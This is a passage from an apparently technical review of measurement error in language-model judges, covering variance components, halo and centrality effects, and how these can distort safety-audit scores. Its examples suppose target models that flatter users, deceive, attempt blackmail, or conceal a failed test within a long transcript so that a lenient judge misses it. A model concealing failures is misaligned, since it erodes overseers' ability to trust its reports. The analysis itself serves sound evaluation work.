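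These projections assume that the 12 judges are a random sample of the models someone might use, which is doubtful for a panel with three versions of Claude Sonnet and two of Claude Opus. A variance estimated from a few judges is also imprecise. In Kishore's example, which uses simulated scores from three models, the estimated variance in model severity is 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Sunkavalli stratified his sample of essays by human score, and a sample with a different spread of quality would have given different coefficients.

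### Self-consistency with a fixed judge

The audit also reports coefficients of at least .80 for nine judges with one call and for the other three with two. Sunkavalli calculated them separately for each judge, with *k* as the number of calls:

φ(k) = σ²_essay / (σ²_essay + σ²_rep / k)

The formula has no terms for severity or the interaction because it treats the judge as fixed. A fixed judge is equally severe in every score, and any peculiar reaction it has to an essay recurs on each repeat, so neither makes it inconsistent with itself. φ(k) measures whether the same judge would give the same scores again, while the .60 in the table measures whether another judge would. With the panel's average replication variance, φ(1) is .88, though a judge that is consistent with itself can still be inaccurate.

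Kishore's simulated data show that repeated scoring can make a judge look more reliable than it is. When one model scored the same responses five times with one prompt, Krippendorff's alpha was typically .93. When Kishore counted the choice of model and prompt wording as sources of error, a single score had a ranking coefficient of .74 and an absolute coefficient of .67. Five repeats raised the ranking coefficient only to .78, whereas four calls spread over two models and two wordings raised it to .88.

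Replication variance also depends heavily on sampling temperature. Sunkavalli collected his scores at a temperature of 0.7, at which a model chooses its words partly at random. When he rescored some essays at temperature zero, replication variance fell by 38% to 100%, depending on the judge, and one judge became deterministic.

Other studies report very different amounts of noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored answers to 29 questions 50 times, and 44.7% of the variance lay within questions, compared with 7.8% for replication in the essay audit. Apparent consistency can also be an artefact of caching. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), Anand found that 99.8% of his repeat requests had initially returned a stored copy of an earlier reply, which would have made his judges seem perfectly consistent if he had not noticed.

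### The AP Chinese study

Severity was the largest source of error in the essay audit, but not in every panel. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) compared human and AI raters on writing tasks from the AP Chinese exam, which American students take for college credit. Thirty students each wrote two stories based on pictures and two replies to emails. Two trained human raters and seven AI models, including ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored the 120 texts from 0 to 6, overall and on three criteria. The AI models received the rubric and sample responses with scores.

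The AI raters differed less in average severity than the two humans did. For stories, the severity variance was 0.036 among the AI raters and 0.091 among the humans. For emails, it was 0.000 and 0.096. But the AI raters' relative severity changed from one email task to the other; their rater-by-task component for emails was 0.188, compared with 0.004 for the humans.

The AI and human raters differed most in the component for particular texts, which combines the three-way interaction of student, task and rater with leftover noise. It was 0.311 for stories and 0.396 for emails among the AI raters, but only 0.068 and 0.088 among the humans. The AI raters agreed fairly well on average scores but much less on which texts were better. With two tasks of each type and two raters, the ranking coefficient for the overall score was .81 for humans and .71 for AI.

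The study also shows how much a coefficient depends on what the analyst treats as fixed. For one AI rater and one email task, the coefficient was .65 when the analyst treated the task as fixed and .29 when the task was random, meaning that it stood for all the email tasks the exam might have set. The coefficients differ because how well a student did relative to the others varied a lot between tasks (a variance of 0.433), and this variance counts as part of what the score is meant to measure if the task is fixed but as error if it is random.

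Song and colleagues also projected that one human and two AI raters would be more reliable than three AI raters. For emails, however, adding a second AI rater to a panel of one human and one AI would lower reliability, because the AI raters would then have two-thirds of the weight in the average. They conclude that hybrid scoring is more promising than AI alone. The study had only 30 students, two human raters and models that are now old, so it is better evidence that severity and interaction do not always go together than of how reliable current judges are.

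### When the object of measurement is a target

Essay marking compares individual essays, whereas a safety evaluation usually compares targets, each scored by its average over many responses. The important interaction is therefore between judge and target, since a judge may be more lenient toward one target than another.

Anand worked out the consequence for a single judge. As the number of test questions grows, the other errors that affect the ranking of targets average out, but the judge-by-target interaction doesn't. The ranking coefficient therefore approaches a ceiling of

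σ²_target / (σ²_target + σ²_target×judge)

He measured the ceiling with about 350,000 scores on a scale from 0 to 5. The judges scored answers to four sets of questions from up to 14 models, each with three prompt configurations. With all nine judges in the pool, the ceilings ranged from .60 to .79, so a single judge was below .80 on every set, however many questions it scored. But he had chosen three of the nine to test the method, including a deliberately weak one. With just the six current models as judges, the ceilings rose to between .80 and .93, and only MT-Bench remained marginally below .80.

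The scoring method mattered more. When the judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one separately, the ceiling rose to .986. However, a target won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Anand presented every pair in both orders to measure this bias.

In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) looked for the best way to use several judges on a fixed budget. Five models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered the 80 two-part questions of MT-Bench and held 50 simulated therapy sessions from the MindEval benchmark. The same five models judged all the results. For each model being judged, the researchers treated an answer's score as the sum of that model's average, a question effect, an effect of the particular answer, a judge offset and a residual.

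The judge offset accounted for more than 94% of the variance in a target's benchmark score when one judge scored one answer per question. The share is this high because averaging over questions reduces the other variance components but not the offset's. For GPT-5.2 on MT-Bench, the offset's variance was 0.339, about 21% of the variance of an individual score. Averaging over 80 questions divides the other components by 80, which raises the offset's share to 96%.

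CyclicJudge rotates the judges so that each scores the same number of answers. The judges' average offsets from the panel then cancel out, with no more judge calls than using one judge throughout. Zhu and colleagues repeatedly sampled their data with five judge calls per question and checked how often the top-ranked target differed from the full panel's choice.

| Use of five judge calls per MT-Bench question | Different target ranked first |
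|---|---|
| One judge scores five answers | 51% |
| A random judge scores each of five answers | 33% |
| All five judges score one answer | 27% |
| The judges take turns over five answers | 20% |

With 50 calls per question, the rate at which rotation picked a different winner fell to 0.2%, while a single judge still did so about half the time. The top three targets were only 0.14 points apart on a 10-point scale, so small biases were enough to change the winner. On MindEval, a single judge changed the winner in 20% of samples, and the other three methods never did.

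Zhu and colleagues estimated the offsets separately for each target, so an offset combines a judge's general severity with its leniency toward that target. If one judge scores every target, the general severity cancels out of the ranking, so the 94% figure doesn't mean that judge bias distorts 94% of a comparison. Rotation removes offsets only relative to the panel's average, so an error that all five judges share remains. It reduces the effect of a judge's reactions to particular questions by averaging, but doesn't eliminate it.

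*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied generalizability theory to safety verdicts. Three judges decided whether each of 141 responses was safe. The responses came from four models answering 36 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark of hazards such as hate speech and self-harm. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average safety rating, the judge-by-item interaction for 16.7%, and the interaction of judge and prompt wording for 12.4%. Differences between items accounted for 20.8%.

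Messing projects that three judges with three prompt wordings would cut the standard error by 49% compared with one judge and one wording, at nine times the cost. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. His study is closer to safety evaluation than essay marking is, but the responses are short and the verdicts binary. His statistical model also has no judge-by-target term, so it can't show whether a judge favoured one of the four target models.

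### Three warnings about borrowed statistics

All these studies vary the judge. An evaluator with only one judge and one prompt may instead use a reliability statistic from educational testing. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested three such statistics that need no human labels and found that none isolates the judge's error.

He created 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten facts. Because he had decided which facts each answer would include, he knew the correct verdict on each one. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned usable verdicts for 180 answers and was wrong on 4.72% of the facts, nearly always by marking a missing fact as present.

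He first warns against treating KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the responses, as the judge's reliability. KR-20 was .5223 for the judge's verdicts and .5231 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have scored almost the same. The value depends mostly on how much the responses differ in quality. In simulations with the error rate held at 4.72%, widening that spread raised KR-20 from .01 to .68.

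The second warning is that Φ(λ), a version of the absolute coefficient for a pass mark λ, is not the probability of a correct pass or fail decision, although it looks like one. It is the average squared distance of true scores from the pass mark, divided by the same average for observed scores. With a pass mark of five facts, the judge's decisions were correct for 92.8% of the answers, while Φ(λ) was .60. For the correct verdicts, Φ(λ) was only .54.

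Livingston–Lewis accuracy, the subject of the third warning, does estimate the probability of a correct classification, but it treats the ten facts as a sample from a larger set and counts chance variation from that sampling as error. At the same pass mark, it was .81 for the judge's verdicts and .78 for the correct ones.

Zhu concludes that a claim about the judge needs either correct labels or a design that varies the judging conditions. He suggests having the judge score the same responses under several wordings of its instructions, which can reveal error even in a judge that always gives the same score to the same input. But three wordings are too few for a precise estimate. In simulations where the coefficient averaged .865, most individual studies gave values between .67 and .99. He also objects to the .7 reliability standard that Choi and colleagues set for judges, because that figure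 also depends on the spread of the responses.

### NIST AI 800-3

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance on all the similar questions that might have been asked. This is again the choice between a fixed and a random facet, applied to questions instead of judges. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, which has a wider margin of error.

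*New Report*, NIST's announcement of the publication, recommends that evaluators choose an explicit statistical model, disclose its assumptions and define which accuracy they are reporting. It also recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, a regression with random effects that suits outcomes such as right or wrong. Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 models and three benchmarks. The method estimated generalized accuracy more precisely than simple averages did, provided its extra assumptions held, and it separated variance between questions from inconsistency on the same question.

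The three benchmarks have answer keys, so the analysis doesn't cover judges. An evaluator who uses judges could add judge and judge-by-target terms to the same kind of model.

### Locating an effect without naming it

A variance table can show where a rater effect lies, as long as the design varies the right facet. If the judge scores on only one occasion, for example, the table has no component in which drift could appear.

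| Effect | Component it enlarges | What the component leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Judge | Which judges are harsh, and whether the whole panel is |
| Halo | Judge by response, across several criteria | Whether one impression spread or the judge had separate reasons |
| Centrality | Judge by response | Whether the judge shrinks differences, stretches them or orders responses differently |
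| Drift | Judge by occasion | Whether the judge became harsher or milder |
| Differential rater functioning | Judge by group | Which group the judge favours |

Variances are averages of squared deviations from a mean, so they don't show the direction of a bias. If all 12 essay judges had scored 100 points higher, every entry in Sunkavalli's table would be the same.

Interaction variance also doesn't show the direction in which judges differ. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10, Judge A gives three transcripts 2, 5 and 8, Judge B gives them 4, 5 and 6, and Judge C gives them 0, 5 and 10. Comparing A with B produces the same interaction variance as comparing A with C, although B's scores are closer together than A's and C's are further apart. An analyst has to look at the scores themselves, or fit a model with separate thresholds for each judge, to tell B from C.

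## Halo: one impression affecting every criterion

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described halo in 1920, in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*. Army officers had rated their men on physique, intelligence, leadership and character. Thorndike found the correlations between these ratings too high and too even to reflect the men's actual qualities. He concluded that even a capable supervisor cannot rate a person's qualities independently, because a general opinion of the person affects every rating.

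Some of the correlation may be real, however. An AI model that tells users what they want to hear will often flatter and deceive them, and an accurate judge should give it high scores for both. In *Ubiquitous Halo* (1981), William Cooper distinguished true halo, the correlation between the qualities themselves, from illusory halo, the part the rater adds. Only illusory halo is an error, but a rater's scores contain both kinds.

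### How a shared impression raises a correlation

Suppose the true scores for sycophancy and deception each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.30. A judge forms a general impression of each transcript, unrelated to the true scores, and adds it to both. If the impression has a variance of 0.50, each of the judge's scores has a variance of 1.50. Their covariance is 0.30 from the true scores plus 0.50 from the impression, so the correlation rises to 0.80/1.50, or 0.53.

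If each score also contains random noise, the correlation is

r = (ρ + v) / (1 + v + n)

where ρ is the true correlation, v the variance of the impression and n the variance of the noise. An analyst observes only r. A value of .53 could come from this judge, or from a judge without halo who scores two qualities that truly correlate at .53. Noise can also hide halo. If n is 1.17, r falls back to .30, so a noisy judge with a strong halo can appear to have exactly the right correlation.

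### Three ways to measure halo

The simplest measure is the raw correlation between a judge's scores on different criteria, which includes true halo, the real correlation between the skills being scored. In Sunkavalli's audit of Portuguese essays, the judges' average raw correlations ranged from .48 to .79, compared with .64 for the human reference scores. He attributes most of this to true halo, since good writers tend to be good at several things.

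Another measure of halo is the spread of a judge's scores within one response, because halo should make those scores more alike. But some responses deserve similar scores on every criterion, and centrality also reduces the spread. If a response deserves a 9, a 5 and a 1 on three criteria and the judge gives it a 6, a 5 and a 4, the standard deviation falls from 3.3 to 0.8, though the judge may have scored each criterion independently and avoided the ends of the scale.

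Residual correlations from a Rasch model are the most refined of the three measures, because subtracting the model's predictions removes the correlation that comes from some essays being better overall than others. Sunkavalli averaged them over the ten pairs of his five criteria to get one figure per judge.

### When a judge disagrees about the whole response

A judge who holds an unusual but defensible view can produce the same residual correlations as a judge with halo. Suppose a target calls a user's weak business plan promising and leaves out its main risk. Most judges see this as tact, and the model predicts a 3 for sycophancy, a 3 for deception and a 2 for harm. Judge A considers the omission serious and gives a 6, a 6 and a 5, with a good reason for each. Judge B dislikes the flattery and gives the same scores without considering deception or harm.

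Both judges have residuals of +3 on every criterion. If this continues over many transcripts, both judges' residuals will be strongly correlated, though only Judge B has halo.

Sunkavalli's Rasch model has one quality value per essay and no term for a judge's own view of that essay, so such views end up in the residuals. They could matter a good deal in his data, where the interaction between judge and essay accounted for 14% of the variance in total scores. Adding a judge-by-essay term would remove halo along with honest disagreement, and so would subtracting each judge's average residual for an essay. The subtraction would also make each judge's remaining residuals for an essay sum to zero, so the residuals for five criteria with no halo would have an average correlation of −.25.

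Unlike the residuals, an experiment can show whether one criterion affects a judge's score on another. A researcher can edit a response so that only one quality changes, then check whether the judge's other scores change. If adding flattery to a transcript raises its deception score even though the target gave the same facts, the judge is scoring deception partly on flattery.

### The essay audit's two comparisons

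Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypothesis that AI judges show more halo than trained human raters. His Portuguese essays had no scores from individual human raters, so he made the comparison on English essays from ASAP sets 7 and 8, two writing tasks for which trained raters had scored several traits separately. For the hypothesis to be supported, the judges' average residual correlation had to exceed the humans' by more than .10.

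Residual correlation averaged .264 for the judges and .148 for the humans, a difference that exceeded the threshold by .016. However, the human raters on set 7 had almost no residual correlation, while those on set 8 had .26, about the same as the judges. Five of the 12 judges met the threshold individually, and the plan had not specified whether the average or the individual results would determine if the test was passed. The comparison was also between Portuguese scores on one rubric and English scores on another.

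After registration, Sunkavalli ran a fairer check, which reversed the earlier result. Eleven judges scored the traits of the same English essays that the humans had scored, and he fitted one Rasch model to judges and humans together for each set.

| Comparison | AI judges | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-registered: Portuguese essays for judges, English for humans | mean .26, range .15 to .49 | .00 to .07 on set 7, .26 on set 8 |
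| Same essays and traits, set 7 | median .19, range .07 to .36 | .36 and .47 |
| Same essays and traits, set 8 | median .37, range .27 to .58 | .53 and .59 |

No judge had a higher figure than the more halo-prone human on either set. On set 8, Nova Pro and Qwen3-32B fell between the two humans, and the other nine judges were below both.

The human raters' scores were the same in both comparisons, but their residual correlations rose from between .00 and .26 to between .36 and .59. Sunkavalli reports that the correlations depend on the calibration but doesn't explain why. The likely cause is how the model estimates each essay's quality. When he fitted it to the two humans alone, the estimate was roughly the average of their scores. If both overrated an essay, their shared opinion raised the estimate and left no residual. In the joint model, the judges outnumbered the humans by 11 to 2, so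 the estimates depended mostly on the judges' scores. An opinion that only the humans shared then appeared in their residuals on every trait.

An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the two humans share a view of each essay that the judges lack, with a variance of 0.3. Each human also has a private impression of the essay, with a variance of 0.2, and each trait score has noise with a variance of 0.5. If the model includes only the humans, the quality estimate absorbs their shared view. Half the difference between their private impressions stays in the residuals, with a variance of 0.1. Ignoring estimation error, the residual correlation is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or .17. If the model instead averages over all 13 raters equally, most of the shared view and the private impressions stays in the residuals, and the correlation is about .44.

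The joint model is therefore biased in the judges' favour. If the same overall impression affected all 11 judges' scores on every trait, the model would count much of it as quality, and the judges' residual correlations would be too low. The reversed result is good evidence against the original claim that judges have more halo than people, but weak evidence that they have less.

Sunkavalli calls the question unresolved. He cites the sensitivity to calibration and the fact that he ran the check only after the hypothesis had passed and a reviewer had objected to the mismatch between the essay sets. If the hypothesis had failed, he might never have run the check. He wants a new pre-registered study in which judges and humans score the same essays on the same traits.

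### Scoring each criterion in its own call

When a language model scores several criteria in one output, each score it writes becomes part of the text from which it generates the next. This is a possible source of halo that a human with a marking sheet has to a lesser degree. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 score news summaries on four criteria in a single output. Its scores for coherence and factual consistency correlated at .979, while those of human experts correlated at .315. The gap is partly due to the experts giving nearly every summary a high score for consistency, since a narrow range of scores lowers a correlation.

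GPT-3.5's coherence scores also agreed more closely with the experts' when it scored coherence first (rank correlation .400) than when it scored coherence third or fourth (.359 or .368). Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that changing the order of the criteria in a joint prompt still shifts the scores that six newer open-weight models give.

One remedy is to ask about each criterion in a separate call, so that the judge never sees its other scores. Sunkavalli tested this on 125 Portuguese essays with the six cheapest judges. The median residual correlation fell from .31 to .16, and five of the six judges improved. However, he made only one separate call per judge, essay and criterion. If those scores were noisier than the originals, noise could explain some of the drop, because it lowers correlations even when the impression is as strong as before.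 He didn't test the remedy on the Claude Sonnet or Opus models.

Separate calls prevent one score from influencing the next, but the judge reads the whole response each time and can form the same general impression of it. The remaining .16 may come from that impression, from real disagreement with the panel, or from skills that are closely related.

Two recent comparisons with human labels found little sign of a general gain in accuracy from reducing halo, although less halo should make a judge's profile of each response more accurate. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on nine sets of human-rated material, including essays, chatbot replies and dialogues. Each judge scored everything twice, once with the whole rubric in one call and once with a separate call for each criterion.

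This gave 27 comparisons of accuracy, one for each judge on each set. The two methods were equivalent to within five points in 16 comparisons, and seven were inconclusive. Whole-rubric scoring was significantly better in two and significantly worse in two. After correction for the number of tests, the only clear differences were on learner essays, where whole-rubric scoring improved accuracy by about six points for Luna and Gemini. Luna's gain is probably due partly to its being less severe with the whole rubric, when it scored the essays 1.05 levels too low on average, compared with 1.28 with separate calls.

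Changing the method changed 24% of Luna's verdicts, 12% of Gemini's and 23% of DeepSeek's. Much of this was ordinary inconsistency, because repeating identical whole-rubric calls on a sample changed 14%, 7% and 12% of verdicts respectively. The method itself therefore had a modest effect of between 3.5 and 10.3 percentage points.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with 12 judges that compared two chatbot replies on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. It measured agreement with human annotators by macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance over the three possible answers (first reply, second reply or tie) so that a common answer doesn't dominate. Judging each criterion in a separate call lowered macro-F1 by 0.2 points out of 100. When the judges also had to write a rationale before each verdict, separate calls lowered it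 by 3.0 points, and every judge did worse.

These results don't contradict Sunkavalli's, because accuracy on single criteria is different from correlation between criteria. They mean that a developer who switches to separate calls to reduce halo shouldn't expect each score to become more accurate, and should check whether severity has changed.

### When an overall impression is a good guess

Halo may reduce accuracy only a little, because a general impression often predicts the score on each criterion well. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) showed this with 140 English essays, nearly all by Asian learners, which 80 trained raters had scored overall and on ten aspects. Bannò, Knill and Gales kept the 12 raters whose infit was acceptable on every scale and used a Rasch model to turn their scores into reference scores. They then prompted GPT-4.1 and two open-weight models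 separately for each aspect and for an overall score.

| Human reference score | Correlation with GPT-4.1's score for the same aspect | Correlation with GPT-4.1's overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | .85 | .93 |
| Logicality | .81 | .92 |
| Willingness to communicate | .34 | .91 |

GPT-4.1's overall score predicted the human score for each of the three aspects better than its own score for that aspect did. This could happen because the human scores barely distinguished the aspects. The humans' overall score correlated with their three aspect scores at .976 to .993. The raters had given the overall score first, which tends to produce halo in the scores that follow.

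Bannò and colleagues suggest halo as one explanation for the pattern, alongside real links between the aspects. But the correlation of .34 suggests that GPT-4.1 itself had little halo on that aspect. If its overall impression had determined its scores for willingness to communicate, those scores would have correlated with the human ones at about .9. When asked about willingness alone, it scored something different from overall quality, so it agreed less with the humans. A developer who chose between judges by their correlation with these human scores would prefer a judge that ignored the criterion.

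Bannò and colleagues therefore standardise the scores on every aspect, subtract each one from the essay's own average, and test whether the judge can identify the aspects that are unusually weak or strong for that essay. An impression that adds the same amount to every aspect cancels out. They report F0.5, which combines precision and recall but gives precision more weight. Guessing would score about 12 out of 100.

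GPT-4.1 averaged 33.7 for weaknesses and 32.0 for strengths, compared with 31.4 and 34.6 for a single human rater. The average of two human raters did better than all three models. So the models recovered some of each essay's profile, about as well as one person did. They could have correlated highly with the reference without recovering any of it.

### Criteria that collapse into one factor

Some judges give such similar scores on different criteria that the scores seem to measure a single underlying dimension, which statisticians call a factor. This loss of distinct criteria is called factor collapse. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, found it on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries. Four judges, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B, compared models' answers with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness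 and style. The rank correlations between most pairs of criteria were above .93, although one would expect at least completeness and conciseness to conflict.

Feuer and colleagues had no human scores on the five criteria, so they could not separate true from illusory halo in the correlations. True halo was probably large, because the models compared ranged from GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022 that would do badly on almost everything. The prompt also contributed to the correlations by saying that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness, even though it told the judges not to mix criteria.

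The judges gave all their scores in one pass. When Feuer and colleagues had them score each criterion separately, the scores changed greatly but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. The influence of earlier scores on later ones is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the models ranked similarly across criteria.

If one impression shapes all of a judge's criterion scores, those scores should predict its overall score well. In *What makes the whole?*, presented at ICML in 2026, Bhat and Varma found that scores on separate criteria accounted for 76% to 93% of the variance in four models' overall scores across summaries, dialogues and essays. This could happen because a judge forms an impression first and derives the criterion scores from it, or because it carefully builds its overall score from the criterion scores.

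Other results from the same study cast doubt on the careful version. How much each criterion seemed to matter to the judges' overall scores was almost unrelated to how much it mattered to humans, with rank correlations between −.07 and .20. Bhat and Varma also made versions of the texts that were worse on one chosen trait, and found that a judge doesn't necessarily respond to such a change as it should, even if its overall score can be rebuilt from its scores on each criterion. The structure of the rubric explained 17 times as much of the variation in how judges combined criteria as the choice of model did, so rewriting a rubric may have more effect than replacing the judge.

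The criterion scores don't always predict the overall score, either. In Feuer and colleagues' data, the five criteria explained 74% of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's overall verdicts but only about 10% in those of DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. DeepSeek's verdicts therefore depended mostly on chance or on something other than the scores it had just given.

### Halo in a safety profile

Petri's judge can score a transcript on 38 criteria at once, so one general impression can affect many scores. Halo would cause false alarms on some of them. With the correlations from the example at the start, a transcript two standard deviations above average for sycophancy should be 0.6 standard deviations above average for deception, but halo would raise that to nearly 1.1. A developer might then spend time investigating deception in a model that is only sycophantic.

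The opposite error is more dangerous. If a target is helpful and polite for 29 turns but conceals a failed test in one other, the judge's favourable impression could lower its deception score so far that nobody reads the transcript. The same impression would raise the score on the few criteria where a high score is good, such as admirable behaviour.

Halo would also make a profile look better supported than it is, because high scores on ten criteria may all reflect the same piece of evidence. The average of 38 scores that all correlate at .30 varies as much as the average of about three independent scores. At .53, it varies as much as the average of fewer than two.

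The studies above used essays, summaries, dialogues and chatbot replies, with about ten criteria at most, so their figures may not apply to long safety rubrics. Mikhailov and colleagues did include safety among their five criteria, and their human annotators saw no difference in safety between the two replies in 94.6% of comparisons. On the Yoruba replies, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama models agreed with the annotators about safety only 6% of the time, because they almost always rated one reply safer. Halo could cause this if a judge that rates a reply better overall also rates it safer, but so could a general tendency to avoid ties.

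A developer could measure halo in a safety profile by rescoring a sample of transcripts with one call per criterion and by editing some of them to add a single kind of misbehaviour. The sample would need plenty of transcripts with real misbehaviour, because if most scores are 1, a handful of bad transcripts will determine the correlations.

In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, scoring each criterion separately took 4.9 times as many calls as scoring them together but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, largely because the judges had to write a verdict and an explanation for every criterion either way. But their texts were short. An audit transcript can be very long, and a separate call for each of 38 criteria means paying full price for it 38 times unless the provider can reuse text it has already processed, usually at a discounted price. Providers can reuse a prompt only up to the point where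 it first differs from an earlier one. Rao and Callison-Burch put the criterion before the response, which ruled out nearly all reuse of the response. For long transcripts, putting the transcript first and the criterion last would let the provider reuse the transcript.

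## Centrality: avoiding the ends of the scale

Centrality is a judge's tendency to avoid the ends of the scale, which makes its scores for different responses too similar. It differs from halo, which makes a judge's scores on different criteria too similar. The opposite of centrality is extremity, which exaggerates the differences between responses. Restriction of range is a broader term for scores that bunch together anywhere on the scale, and centrality is the case where they bunch in the middle.

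The table below shows how four invented judges would score the same four transcripts from 1 to 10. The severe judge subtracts 1 from every true score. The central judge moves every true score 30% closer to 5.5, the midpoint of the scale, and the extreme judge moves it 20% farther away. The last judge moves every true score 70% closer to 8, which bunches its scores near the top.

| | True score | Severe | Central | Extreme | Restricted range |
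|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript 1 | 2 | 1 | 3.05 | 1.30 | 6.20 |
| Transcript 2 | 4 | 3 | 4.45 | 3.70 | 6.80 |
| Transcript 3 | 7 | 6 | 6.55 | 7.30 | 7.70 |
| Transcript 4 | 9 | 8 | 7.95 | 9.70 | 8.30 |
| Average | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 7.25 |
| Standard deviation | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

Severity makes a judge's average score wrong but doesn't affect the spread. A central judge's scores are too close together but have the right average, so an analyst who checked only severity would find nothing wrong.

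### How centrality hides a serious transcript

If a transcript has true score *T*, the central judge's score is

X = 5.5 + 0.7(T − 5.5)

A transcript that deserves a 9 is 3.5 points above the midpoint. The judge shrinks this distance to 2.45 and gives the transcript a 7.95. A developer who reads only transcripts that average 8 or more over several scorings will miss it. If the judge had to give whole numbers, it would round 7.95 up to 8, and the developer would read the transcript. But a transcript that deserves an 8 would get 7.25, which rounds to 7, so the developer would miss that one.

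Agreement statistics barely show the problem. The central judge's scores in the table correlate perfectly with the true ones, and weighted kappa is .94. Comparing two targets instead of reading absolute scores helps only partly. The targets stay in the right order, but if their true averages are 4 and 3, the judge's scores put them 0.7 points apart instead of 1.

If most transcripts in a real audit are harmless, centrality can look like a constant tendency to score high. Suppose 95 transcripts deserve a 1 and five deserve a 9. The true average is 1.40, but the central judge's average is 2.63. Subtracting the difference of 1.23 from every score would lower the five serious transcripts from 7.95 to 6.72, further below the flagging threshold. A correction has to stretch the scale as well as shift it, as linear and equipercentile equating do.

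### Thresholds, weights and simpler indices

Eckes and Jin divide research on centrality into two lines: indices computed from an existing model, and new models with a separate term for centrality. Separate Rasch thresholds for each judge can capture centrality, but on a scale from 1 to 10 they require nine estimates per judge. In *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments*, Jin and Eckes describe a model that needs only one. It multiplies the shared thresholds τ_k by a weight ω_j for each judge. A weight above 1 indicates centrality, and a weight below 1 indicates extremity.

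Adding the weight also changes the estimates of quality. Jin and Eckes report that in earlier data from TestDaF, the German exam, it changed candidates' ranks by about five places on average in writing and three in speaking.

The weight assumes that a judge stretches all its thresholds in proportion. Separate thresholds can also describe a judge that readily gives a 1 but avoids giving a 10. *When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings*, a 2026 conference paper, adds terms for each combination of rater and threshold, and reports that severity at particular steps affected pass–fail decisions. Sachdeva and Boudol use the order of the thresholds to check whether the answer categories in hate speech ratings work properly.

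If all the AI judges on a panel avoid the ends of the scale equally, an analyst needs outside reference scores to detect it, because none of these models can identify it from the panel's scores alone. Doubling every judge's weight and halving every shared threshold leaves their products unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. The weights therefore only compare judges with each other, as severity estimates do.

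Simpler indices need no extra parameter. One is the correlation between a judge's residuals and the model's expected scores. If the expected scores equaled the true scores in the table above, the central judge's residuals would be +1.05, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.05. These fall as the expected score rises, so the correlation is negative. Analysts also use the standard deviation of a judge's thresholds, the standard deviation of its raw scores, and infit, the weighted average of its squared residuals.

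### When infit gives the wrong answer

Analysts have often taken an infit well below 1 as a sign of centrality. Jin and Eckes tested this by simulating 25 raters with known centrality. The raters scored 1,000 people on four criteria, using a five-category scale. Two criteria were easy and two were hard, and the simulations varied the difference in difficulty between the two pairs. The table gives each index's average correlation with true centrality.

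| Index | Expected value for a central rater | Difficulties of ±1 logit | ±1.5 logits | ±2 logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infit | Low | −.71 | −.04 | .60 |
| Correlation of residuals with expected scores | Negative | −.98 | −.98 | −.98 |
| Standard deviation of the rater's thresholds | High | .98 | .98 | .98 |
| Standard deviation of raw scores | Low | −.93 | −.95 | −.96 |

In the simulation, centrality lowered infit when the criteria were similar in difficulty but raised it when they differed widely. The most central rater had an average infit of 0.90 with the narrowest spread of difficulties and 1.45 with the widest. With a wide spread, the model predicts high scores on the easy criteria and low scores on the hard ones, so a central rater's middling scores produce large residuals, which raise infit. Safety rubrics probably have a wide spread, since target models flatter users far more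 often than they attempt blackmail.

The raw standard deviation did nearly as well as the model-based indices and is easy to calculate. It compares raters fairly only if they scored similar responses, which a crossed design guarantees. But random errors spread out a judge's scores and can hide centrality. If the central judge in the first table also made random errors with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, its scores would be spread as widely as the true scores.

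In real data from the TestDaF speaking test, 31 raters used a four-category scale for some tasks and a three-category scale for others. Their infit values on the two scales were almost unrelated (r = .09), while their raw standard deviations correlated at .76. So raters seem fairly consistent in how much of the scale they use, and infit doesn't measure this.

This weakens the main comparison of centrality in human and AI raters. In *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, Jiao, Song and Lee (2025) had ten AI models and two trained humans score 120 AP Chinese texts by 30 students. They treated an infit below 0.7 as a sign of centrality. On the overall scores, the humans' infit values were 0.58 and 0.60, and the AI models' ranged from 0.70 to 1.41. Jiao and colleagues concluded that the humans showed minor centrality and the AI raters no evident centrality, though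 OpenAI's o1 had an infit of 0.64 on language use.

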